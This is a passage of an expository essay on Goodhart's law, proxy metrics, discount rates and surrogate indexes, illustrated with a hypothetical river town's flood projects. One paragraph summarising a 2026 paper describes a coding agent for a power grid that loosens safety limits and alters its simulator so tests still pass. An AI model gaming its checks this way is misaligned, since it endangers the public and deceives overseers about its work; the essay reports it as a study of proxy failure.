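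The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Under pressure to raise it, some forces offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including ones they probably had not committed. Soviet factories made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, when their targets were for total weight, and their smallest products when their targets were for the number of items.

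These stories involve different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores include the luckiest errors | A city honours the school with this year's best results, and next year they fall |
| Extremal | The link holds in the ordinary range but not far outside it | Shorter hospital stays often go with better care, but the hospital with the very shortest may be sending ill people home |
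| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the target | Children in homes full of books read better, so a city gives every family a box of books that nobody opens |
| Adversarial | People with their own aims manipulate the measure | A burglar confesses to crimes he did not commit |

Regressional error affects every inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest type to correct, because a statistician can estimate how far the top scores will fall. Extremal failures are harder to foresee, since the relationship between proxy and goal may look sound until someone optimises hard enough to leave the range of past experience. Causal failures can happen even when a planner understands the system well. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an official who puts windmills where the wind is strongest, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

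### Paying for the part that can be counted

A measure can also do harm when everyone is honest. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who divides her time between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. In the simplest version she has two tasks, and an hour of either is equally tiring. On a fixed salary she has no financial reason to favour one over the other. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes an hour on it worth more to her, so she shifts her time to it and neglects the other.

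The employer would have to reward both tasks at the same rate to keep people doing both. It cannot reward work it cannot measure, so that rate must be zero. Holmström and Milgrom therefore concluded that a flat salary can be the best contract even when part of the job is easy to count, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. An employer can also split the job, giving the countable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

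Suppose an officer in the river town has 40 hours a week to register households for flood alerts and help frail residents plan their evacuation. An alert does little for someone who cannot get out, so we can model the protection she provides as the product of the hours she spends on each task. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the town pays a bonus for registrations and she spends 35 hours on them and 5 on evacuation plans, protection falls to 175. The town's annual report will show the 75 per cent rise in registrations but not the 56 per cent fall in protection.

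Rewarding a different measure may just distort behavior in a different way. Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff on the number of people they interviewed, which led to quick, useless interviews. Rating staff on the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on those easiest to place.

### The best of 1,000 options

The option with the highest score tends to have a true value below that score, even if nobody reacts to the measure. Suppose consultants design 1,000 versions of the warning system and score each one. The true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

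Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best score will be about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of any given score, and the winning design's true value is only about 2.3.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the general formula for normal distributions. The real share of a very high score is

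(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which measures how far they move together. With independent errors, the share is 80 per cent if the error has a quarter of the true value's variance, and 20 per cent if it has four times as much.

The next table returns to equal variances and varies the number of designs.

| Designs scored | Best score | Its true value | Highest true value available |
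|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the council compares more designs, its disappointment with the one it picks grows, but so does the quality of that design. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign. Among the very highest scores, the link between score and true value weakens towards zero, yet choosing a higher score still gives a better result on average.

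The remedy is to halve every score before using it. Halving does not change the order of equally noisy scores, but it can change how they rank against more reliable ones. A design that scores 4.6 on this noisy scale is worth about 2.3 on average, less than one that scores 3 on an almost exact test.

### When a few errors are enormous

The benign result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. With a standard normal distribution, an error above 4 is about 700 times rarer than an error above 2. Some errors have a heavier tail, so extreme values are much more common. If the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x², an error above 4 is only four times rarer than an error above 2.

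For example, the river town ranks 1,000 houses for a buy-out by the danger to the people in them, and the true danger is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The records are correct except for ten houses, scattered at random, where a typing mistake has added 100. The true danger averages 5 across the whole list. It averages 9.1 in the top 100, because most of those houses really are dangerous, but only 7.5 in the top 20. The top ten are all mistakes and average 5, so choosing from them is no better than choosing at random from the whole list.

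If the mistakes occurred only in records for the safest houses, perhaps because nobody checks those records, the ten top-ranked houses would all have a danger close to 0. Choosing them would then be worse than ignoring the ranking.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a version of the first result. When true values have an upper limit and independent errors follow a power law, like the 1/x² example but with a thinner tail, stricter selection first raises the average true value and then lowers it to where it would be with no selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption of independence and proved a version of the second. In their example, larger errors tend to go with smaller true values, and the average true value among the highest scores falls towards zero, its minimum. Under one setting, doubling the score needed for selection cuts that average to a quarter. A thinner tail makes the fall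 faster in this example, so the effect of selection depends on where the large errors occur as well as on the weight of the tail.

High scores on a proxy metric remain trustworthy if the target has a heavier tail than the proxy's errors. Flood losses often have a heavy tail because a few streets suffer far more than the rest. A huge damage estimate could therefore be real, but it could also come from a misplaced decimal point, and a site visit is a cheap way to check.

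A proxy that correlates well with the true goal overall can still select a bad option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a content recommendation system and scored each with a measure that underestimated how far people's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while another version scored 56,539.

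For heavy-tailed errors, a suggested rough limit is to select no more strictly than the top half of the options if the proxy's correlation with the target is 0.9, and the top 14 per cent if it is 0.99. Safely choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are too strict when the target also has a heavy tail. In one such case, harm appeared only when selection was stricter than about one in four million.

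Maier, Maier and David (2025), writing about AI training in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance where optimising a proxy becomes harmful, because finding that point would require the description of the target that the proxy replaces. A town is in a better position because it can send someone to inspect the ten houses at the top of its list before buying them.

### What a capable optimiser does with an imperfect proxy

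Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result about software agents. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy that scores outcomes and cannot be changed afterwards. The agent learns exactly how its environment works, then chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. Outcomes also have scores based on the designer's true preferences, but the agent never sees them.

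They compare an agent that acts without any information with a highly capable agent that pursues a randomly chosen objective. The first does little harm. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The second may rearrange the world into something its designer would hate. They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a safety threshold set between the values of these two outcomes. Their example is a coding agent for a power grid, which earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

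Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

D measures how far the required performance is above what a random objective would give. The other term, p, is the highest chance that any single outcome is attainable, averaged over the environments the agent might face. p matters because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank a long list of fallbacks correctly.

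Suppose true values run up to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and a random objective gives 0.01, including the theorem's margin for variation. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so the designer would have to answer more than two billion questions. If p is one in ten, the minimum is 23 questions.

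The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since anyone who knows that one flood is bad can guess that a similar flood is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups whose members all have the same value, but leave other kinds of generalisation for later work.

They also prove that limited optimisation can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If the agent is penalised for straying from its safe default behaviour, some combination of proxy and penalty level will give a better result than the default, as long as some default actions are better than others. This holds however little information the designer can supply. Similarly, in the ranking of houses, a random house from the top 100 was a better choice than a random house from the top ten. The law doesn't specify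 how large the penalty should be.

A public agency fits these assumptions badly. The river town is choosing among three projects, not searching billions of possible futures, and it understands its river only roughly. Councillors can change the objective after they see the results, and voters can replace the councillors. The law also forbids some methods even when they would work, whereas the theorem covers only objectives based on outcomes. The danger is greater when many clever people search for weaknesses in a rule that rarely changes. Thousands of advisers study tax codes for loopholes, for example, and legislatures have to keep amending them. An agency that let software search a very large number of options against a fixed score would also come closer to the theorem's assumptions.

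### Drugs that steadied the heart and raised deaths

After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, expecting the drugs to prevent deaths as well. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, and normally only patients for whom they found one entered the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to that drug or a placebo.

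Debra Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), or about 37 more deaths than expected at the placebo rate. Researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, in a follow-up trial until they stopped that trial too. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

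This is a clear case of causal failure, because the proxy improved while the target got worse. Patients were randomly assigned to receive the drug, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. The likely explanation is that the drugs could also trigger more dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart, which counting extra beats did not reveal. Years of data linking extra beats to death could not have shown whether suppressing those beats would save lives, because the data came from people whose beats varied naturally.

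### Fire stations and response times in New York

From 1968, RAND analysts helped New York's fire department decide where to put its engines, using travel time as a proxy for safety. One of their tools, which Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum published in 1973, was the rule that the average distance to a fire is roughly proportional to the square root of the area per available fire company. By this rule, closing one of ten available companies in an area raises the average distance by only about 5 per cent.

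In the first round of cuts, in 1972, the city closed six fire companies and moved several others. It made further cuts in the mid-1970s as its finances collapsed. Meanwhile, fire and abandonment destroyed much of the South Bronx. Joe Flood reports in *The Fires* (2010) that seven Bronx census tracts lost more than 97 per cent of their buildings between 1970 and 1980.

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the best-known critics, charged that the models made cuts in poor neighbourhoods, where fires were most common, look scientific. They argued that travel time was a poor measure of damage, and that the site-selection model assumed engines were waiting in their stations when in busy districts they were often already at another fire. If six of the ten companies are usually out, closing one leaves three free instead of four, which by the square-root rule raises the average distance by about 15 per cent.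 Critics also disputed a stopwatch study of engine journeys, from which the analysts had concluded that the time of day made little difference to speed.

The modellers knew that travel time was a stand-in for lives and property lost. Warren Walker, Jan Chaiken and Edward Ignall explained in *Fire Department Deployment Analysis* (1979) that nobody had a reliable estimate of the losses caused by each minute of delay. They therefore recommended considering travel times alongside workloads and local hazards, and leaving the decision to officials. Defenders of the work add that the city was going to cut spending anyway, that the models helped it find the cuts that increased travel times least, and that fires had been rising steeply before the first closure.

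Both sides may be partly right. Landlords' neglect, arson and poverty were driving the fires, and no comparison isolates the effect of the closures. But the critics are right about the proxy, whatever caused the fires. An average counts a minute's delay in a crowded tenement the same as a minute's delay on a street of detached houses, though the first is likely to kill more people. Flood also reports that officials spared some stations in neighbourhoods with political influence, which no metric would have prevented.

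### Health spending as a measure of need

Many American hospitals use software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra care. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors examined one widely used program. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. Using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, the researchers compared the program's scores with the patients' actual health.

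The hospital automatically considered patients for extra care if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Care for Black patients had cost about $1,800 a year less on average than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The program predicted costs accurately for both groups, but cost was a poor measure of need. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity at the cut-off would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

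This measure did harm without anyone gaming it, and checking the predictions against later spending would only have confirmed that the software predicted spending accurately. The researchers found the disparity by comparing the scores with health records that had not been used to set them. The company that made the program repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Working with the researchers, it replaced predicted cost with a mix of predicted cost and predicted health, which cut the measured bias by 84 per cent.

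### Choosing a proxy for the river town

A council choosing a proxy should first write out each link by which the measure is supposed to affect the target, with the evidence for it. CAST shows why a correlation is not enough. The council should then ask the people who will work under the measure how they could raise it without helping anyone, since they usually know. It should also ask whom the measure would miss. The table applies these steps to three measures of the warning system.

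| Proxy | Path to fewer deaths | How to raise it without saving anyone | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirens installed | People hear that a flood is coming | Put them wherever installation is cheapest | Whether anyone hears them and leaves |
| Households registered for alerts | Warnings reach people at home | Sign up the easiest households and keep dead phone numbers | People who cannot leave without help |
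| Share of residents who leave in an unannounced drill | People get out before the water arrives | Hold drills on dry weekday afternoons | Night-time floods, visitors and blocked roads |

The drill is the best of these measures because it has the fewest steps between it and a life saved. It also costs the most and annoys residents, so the town may hold one a year and count registrations between drills.

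Past results can help with the choice, but usually less than people hope. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied how to choose among 69 candidate proxies using 262 past experiments on customers. Confirming a proxy requires the same slow, noisy measure it is meant to replace. In that study, only about a tenth of the variation in the slow measure reflected real effects, and for a typical candidate the 262 experiments provided as much evidence as about ten equally informative ones. A town that has changed its warning system twice has far less evidence and must rely more on reasoning about causes.

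The last step is to collect a second measure that nobody is rewarded for. After each real alert, outside researchers could ask a random sample of households whether the warning reached them and what they did. If registrations keep rising while the share of households that left stays flat, the council should stop trusting registrations. Campbell gives some evidence that independent checks work. In Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to test questions, and an outside evaluator caught them. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because until then little money or power had depended on the census. If the council starts using the household survey to set budgets, it will need another independent check.

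As evidence about the target builds up, the proxy should get less weight. Chou works out how to combine the two when an experiment measures both. With the figures from one of Chou's simulations, the proxy should get about 93 per cent of the weight when each group has 1,000 people, but only about 11 per cent when each has 20,000. One flood without a death should therefore hardly change the river town's view of its warning system, but twenty years of records from fifty similar towns should outweigh any number of drills.

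## Judging effects that take decades to appear

Even twenty years of records would not show all the effects of a flood project. A policy can do well on every measure for one generation while building up harm for the next. Two American policies for protecting life and property, putting out wildfires quickly and building levees, may have done this.

### Putting out every fire by morning

In 1935 the US Forest Service told its crews to bring every wildfire under control by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. The service dropped this "10 a.m. policy" in the 1970s, but American agencies still put out nearly all fires while they are small. The benefit of stopping a fire is visible the next morning, but the harm comes later, when the brush and dead wood it would have burned feed other fires.

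Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, describe another effect, which they call suppression bias. Crews can stop mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that escape tend to be severe. Because almost no landscape is free of firefighting, the researchers had nothing to compare real forests against, so they built a simulation. They started 1,000 fires with randomly drawn dates, winds and moisture, and ran each one without firefighting and under four firefighting strategies. They did this at 25 levels of dryness and repeated it all 40 times, for a total of five million fires, then simulated another five million at different levels of fuel.

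Under the most aggressive strategy in the model, crews reached each fire after an hour. Average severity, on a scale of ecological damage from 0 to 3, was 0.21 higher than without firefighting. Climate change would take 102 years to raise severity by that much, assuming high greenhouse gas emissions. As the climate dried, the area burned doubled every 14 years with aggressive firefighting and every 39 years without it.

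These results are less alarming than they sound. Suppose 100 fires start, ten of them severe, and crews put out 85 of the mild ones. Severe fires now make up two-thirds of those that remain, though their number hasn't changed. The simulated area burned doubled faster with firefighting because it started from a much lower level, and the total was still smaller than without firefighting. The argument that suppression makes future losses worse therefore depends mostly on the build-up of fuel, which the model leaves out because no fire in it affects a later one. Its severity scale measures harm to plants and soil, not deaths or burned homes.

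Another simulation study, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, reports a larger benefit from firefighting. In its simulated Mediterranean landscapes, more years of bad fire weather increased the area burned by up to 64 per cent without firefighting. Strong active firefighting cut the area burned by up to about 89 per cent, and by nearly as much in a worse climate.

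Kreider and colleagues suggest letting mild fires burn where that is safe and concentrating on the more intense fires that crews can still stop. In their model, this reduced the share of each fire that burned severely by about 15 per cent compared with no firefighting. They accept that the approach may be impractical or dangerous near homes and would probably mean more frequent light smoke. An agency judged on the acres burned each year also has a reason to avoid it, since every mild fire left alone adds to that year's total.

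### Building behind levees

In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, the American geographer Gilbert White (1945) made a similar argument, calling flood losses "largely acts of man". He estimated that floods in the United States killed about 83 people a year and destroyed at least $75 million of property. In most places the rivers had changed little, but people had moved onto the floodplains. Engineers asked whether a floodplain was worth protecting, but seldom asked whether people could use it differently.

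White did not oppose all levees. He cited New Orleans as an example of a wise adjustment. People there carried on business behind a levee, with the river high above the streets. Sixty years later, floodwalls and levees in the city failed during Hurricane Katrina. Most of the city flooded and hundreds of people died.

In a pamphlet, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's levees, credits White with showing that flood-control structures can increase damage by encouraging people to develop the land behind them. Expected yearly damage is the yearly chance of a flood multiplied by the damage it would do. If a levee cuts that chance from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, expected damage falls by 80 per cent. It would return to its old level only if the property at risk grew fivefold, and a single flood would then do five times as much damage.

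Building on floodplains did continue. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks* reported on a later study by White's group in Chicago, which mapped urban growth on floodplains after the country had spent $4 billion on flood protection in 21 years. But towns were growing everywhere in those years, so the growth on floodplains alone does not show that levees caused it.

In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) compared the change in housebuilding in areas that got new levees with the change in areas without them. They found that new levees raised the rate of housebuilding by more than 50 per cent, an effect that faded over several decades. The comparison is fair only if housebuilding would have changed equally in both kinds of area without the new levees, which is doubtful if officials build levees where they expect growth.

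Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, used records of thousands of levees and about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more on the protected floodplain than in the surrounding county. In some counties, however, growth slowed. The researchers also found signs that the effect had reversed over time, which they attribute to tighter floodplain regulation.

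A 50 per cent rise in housebuilding is far too small to cancel out the benefit of a good levee. Suppose the number of homes on a floodplain would double in forty years without a levee. If the levee increases building by half, there would be 2.5 times as many homes as at the start, 25 per cent more than without it. If it also cuts the chance of a flood by 80 per cent, expected damage is still 75 per cent lower. The evidence therefore supports a partial offset, as Georgic and Klaiber suggest. The offset could be larger for deaths, because people who feel safe may not prepare, and one breach could flood a crowded district at night.

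### How much a death in year 40 counts

Suppose the river town's levee attracts flats and offices to the land behind it, and in year 40 a flood breaks through and kills eight people who would otherwise have lived elsewhere. At $14.2 million each, those deaths count as a $113.6 million loss in that year. The council has to decide how much to subtract for them from the levee's score today.

The usual method is to apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit or harm counts for less. At a rate r, a harm of size H in t years counts today as

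H ÷ (1 + r)^t

The table applies this to the eight deaths, with all figures in millions of dollars. The original figures for all three projects are treated as already in present-day terms, so the warning system stays at 137.8 and the buy-out at 145.2.

| Discount rate | Amount subtracted | Levee's score | Levee's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7.6 | 170.8 | First |
| 3% | 34.8 | 143.6 | Second, behind the buy-out |
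| 2% | 51.4 | 127.0 | Last |
| 0% | 113.6 | 64.8 | Last |

The levee ranks first at any discount rate above about 3.1 per cent and last at any rate below about 2.6 per cent. Official rates have fallen on both sides of this band. In 2003 the White House budget office told American agencies to use both 3 and 7 per cent. It based the lower rate on the return on government bonds and the higher on the pre-tax return on private investment. The Biden administration replaced both with 2 per cent in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 guidance in 2025. That change alone could have moved the levee from last place to second at 3 per cent, or to first at 7 per cent.

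Britain's Treasury has long built its rate from separate parts, using a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + μg

Here ρ is 1.5 per cent, which covers impatience and the chance that a catastrophe will make the future benefit irrelevant. Expected income growth, g, is 2 per cent. μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer, and the Treasury sets it at 1. The total is 3.5 per cent, with lower rates after thirty years. For risks to life and health, the Treasury drops the growth term, because a longer life is not worth less to someone who is richer. That leaves 1.5 per cent, and at that rate the river town's levee would score about 116 and come last.

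### The dispute over discounting lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that the date of a harm has no moral importance in itself. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. They argued that each of the usual reasons for discounting concerns something only roughly correlated with time. If distant effects are less certain, an analyst should weight them by their probability. If future people will be richer, that is a reason to give less weight to their money, but not to their lives.

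The main reply is about opportunity cost, or what the same money could achieve elsewhere. Invested at 3 per cent above inflation, $14.2 million doubles in about 24 years. If preventing a death still costs the same, the money will then prevent two deaths instead of one. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin showed in 1983 that if an agency discounts money but not lives, every life-saving programme looks better when started a year later, so the agency never starts any of them.

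This argument depends on what money can earn, so it works only if someone invests the money. To make up for the eight deaths, the river town could put $34.8 million into a fund earning 3 per cent. By year 40 the fund would hold $113.6 million, enough to prevent eight deaths elsewhere at $14.2 million each. If the council sets up this fund and protects it from other demands for forty years, $34.8 million is the right amount to subtract; otherwise, no lives saved elsewhere will offset the eight deaths.

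The official American value of preventing a death may also keep rising with incomes. If it rises by 1 per cent a year above inflation, a 3 per cent discount rate acts on lives much like a 2 per cent rate, and the levee's score falls to 126.5, which puts it last. A council that discounts future deaths at the full rate but keeps their value at today's level gives them too little weight.

Uncertainty about the right rate is a further reason to use a lower one. Suppose the council thinks that 1 per cent and 7 per cent are equally likely to be right. It should average the amounts it might have to subtract, $76.3 million and $7.6 million, which gives about $41.9 million. The levee then scores 136.5, just behind the warning system. If the council averaged the rates instead, it would use 4 per cent, and the levee would score 154.7 and rank first. The economist Martin Weitzman used this reasoning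 to argue for rates that decline over time, because the lowest plausible rate largely determines the average for very distant effects.

Parfit and Cowen seem right that a later death is no less bad than an earlier one, and Keeler and Cretin are right that an agency cannot ignore what money could earn. The two views are compatible if the council counts each death at full weight and states separately what it will do with any money it saves. The river town should publish the levee's score at several discount rates and state beside it that the town expects eight deaths in year 40.

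### Predicting a long-run effect from early results

Discounting determines how much eight future deaths count, but the council still has to predict whether there will be eight. A forty-year experiment would end too late to inform the decision. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several early results into a prediction of the later one.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the method with the example of a cash payment to parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the payment helps children to finish high school, but have only followed them to the age of ten. They proceed in three steps:

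1. They take older records on other children and work out how well enrolment, test scores and height at ten predict finishing school at 18.
2. They apply that formula to every child in the experiment, which gives each child a predicted chance of finishing school. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. They compare the average index of children whose parents received the payment with that of children whose parents did not.

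Suppose, using invented figures, that in the older records each extra test point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and being enrolled at age ten goes with a 20 percentage point higher chance. If the payment raises scores by four points and enrolment by five percentage points, the predicted increase in the share of children finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2, or three percentage points.

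The method depends on three assumptions. First, the people who received the treatment must be comparable to those who did not, which random assignment ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the long-run outcome only through the early measures, and no hidden factor may affect both those measures and the outcome. Third, the link between the early measures and the long-run outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment.

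The second assumption failed for the heart drugs in the CAST trial, which caused deaths through a route that counting extra heartbeats missed. Using several measures reduces this danger but does not remove it. Athey and colleagues give the example of judging an online advert by clicks. A misleading advert gets many clicks but few sales. Its visitors leave quickly, so also measuring the time they spend on the site helps to expose it. In the school example, the payment might improve children's social skills, which nobody measured.

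Researchers who have only the older records and the short experiment cannot test the second and third assumptions, because no record in either set contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome. They need at least one case in which someone recorded the treatment and then waited to measure the long-run outcome.

### Six quarters to predict nine years

Athey and colleagues found such a case in Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a California scheme from the late 1980s to help people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were assigned to the scheme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers followed both for nine years. The scheme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. The effect was large at first and then faded.

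To test the index, the researchers hid Riverside's later results. They estimated the link between early and late employment from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been assigned to the scheme there. The table compares the index with the simpler approach of assuming that the average effect so far will last. The true effect is 6.4.

| Quarters of data used | Effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
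|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the simple approach's estimate was nearly double the true effect. The index also predicted a pay gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249.

The test conditions favoured the index. The outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, including the six early ones, and the other sites ran versions of the same scheme in the same state at the same time. Even so, the assumption that the samples were comparable failed the researchers' own statistical test. Without that assumption, six quarters of data were consistent with anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. Without the assumption that the scheme affected later employment only through the early measures, the range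 ran from a loss of 18.6 to a gain of 12.4. The accurate prediction therefore depended a good deal on assumptions that a council could not have checked in advance.

Athey and colleagues accept that one success is not enough and propose a public library of indexes that have matched long-run results. Such a library could already be useful for a new job-training scheme, but one for levees would take much longer to build.

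### Nine trials in poorer countries

Bernard and colleagues tried the method on nine randomised trials that had run for 5 to 20 years. The trials included cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and treatment for parasitic worms in Kenya. For each trial, they hid the long-run results, predicted them from earlier surveys, and compared the predictions with what had happened. They trained the prediction model on the trial's own comparison group, which should make the samples about as comparable as possible.

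All ten versions of the method the researchers tried gave estimates that were too low on average, typically by about 0.05 standard deviations, or about half the average true effect of 0.105. The researchers think the early surveys did not measure some of the ways the programmes helped. They found some evidence that errors were smaller for simpler programmes, but could not tell whether predictions further ahead were less accurate.

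They suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower limit on a long-run benefit. This is less reassuring for a policy that may do harm. In eight of the nine trials, the predictions tended to move in the same direction as the true effects, but by much less. If predicted harms are also too small, the estimate would understate a levee's long-run danger, and a council would be wrong to treat it as cautious.

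The index also seems more precise than it is. Its margins of error in these trials were about half as wide as those from the actual long-run results, because it leaves out everything about later life that the early measures don't predict. Those margins don't account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

### What technology companies have learned

Technology companies have far more experiments to learn from. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes with good early effects rarely had bad effects later. They also found it hard to improve on using an early measurement of the outcome they cared about. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a clear early effect was followed by a clear effect in the opposite direction, and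 had not found one.

The exceptions mostly involved pricing, getting more money from players of online games, and the quality of content. Facebook randomly chose a group of users and removed some of the signals that keep poor content, such as clickbait, out of their feeds. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more views of posts and other items, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

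In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions based on 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two agreed about 95 per cent of the time on whether a change had a clear effect and in which direction. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because 79 per cent of the changes had no clear effect at 63 days, so always predicting no effect would have been right that often. The predictions identified only 65 per cent of the changes that proved clearly beneficial, but none of the changes they predicted to be beneficial proved clearly harmful.

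*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash against both of the assumptions that random assignment doesn't guarantee. It proposes predicting each new effect from the effects of similar past experiments instead of using the index, which requires a large number of such experiments.

### From apps to institutions

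"Long term" means 63 days at Netflix and 55 at DoorDash. The harm in the Facebook experiment appeared within two years, while the river town's levee takes forty years to do its damage. A low rate of reversals within two months is therefore weak evidence about the rate over forty years.

The number of experiments also matters. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for missing a third of its good ideas by running about 53 per cent more short tests. A town that builds one levee cannot do this, and it has no stock of past experiments to learn from.

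The standard index was also designed for treatments that end, such as a training course, whereas a levee stays in place. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the index to permanent changes, which keep affecting people after the early measurements stop, by repeatedly carrying the early results forward. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method cut the error by about 60 per cent compared with two simpler forecasts. But it assumes that early behaviour captures how people will go on responding, which is a problem for levees because early data can't include the builders who arrive decades later.

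Even within one company, a prediction may not carry over from one kind of change to another. Participants in the workshop told Sigerson and colleagues that an index built from experiments on notifications could be badly misleading about changes to how an app ranks its content. They also warned that companies stop experiments that start badly, so most of the long-run evidence comes from changes that looked good or had small effects. Public agencies have a similar gap in their evidence because they rarely keep tracking the effects of a scheme they have cancelled.

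The most useful lesson from the apps may be that reversals occurred when the benefit was immediate and the cost accumulated out of sight. At Facebook, the early measure rewarded something that people clicked on at once but gradually tired of. Fire suppression and levees follow the same pattern. A town should therefore be more suspicious of early success when it can identify something that is slowly building up, such as fuel in a forest or homes on low ground.

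It can then measure that directly. The river town could count building permits and night-time residents behind the levee every year, and compare the counts with records from towns that built levees forty years ago. If few people have moved in by year 10, eight extra deaths in year 40 become less likely. If the number of residents has doubled, the council has thirty years to restrict building or plan evacuations.

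### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Counting permits helps with a danger that someone has already foreseen. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that foreseeable effects are a tiny part of what follows from an act. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Sparing her had terrible results that the bandit could not have predicted.

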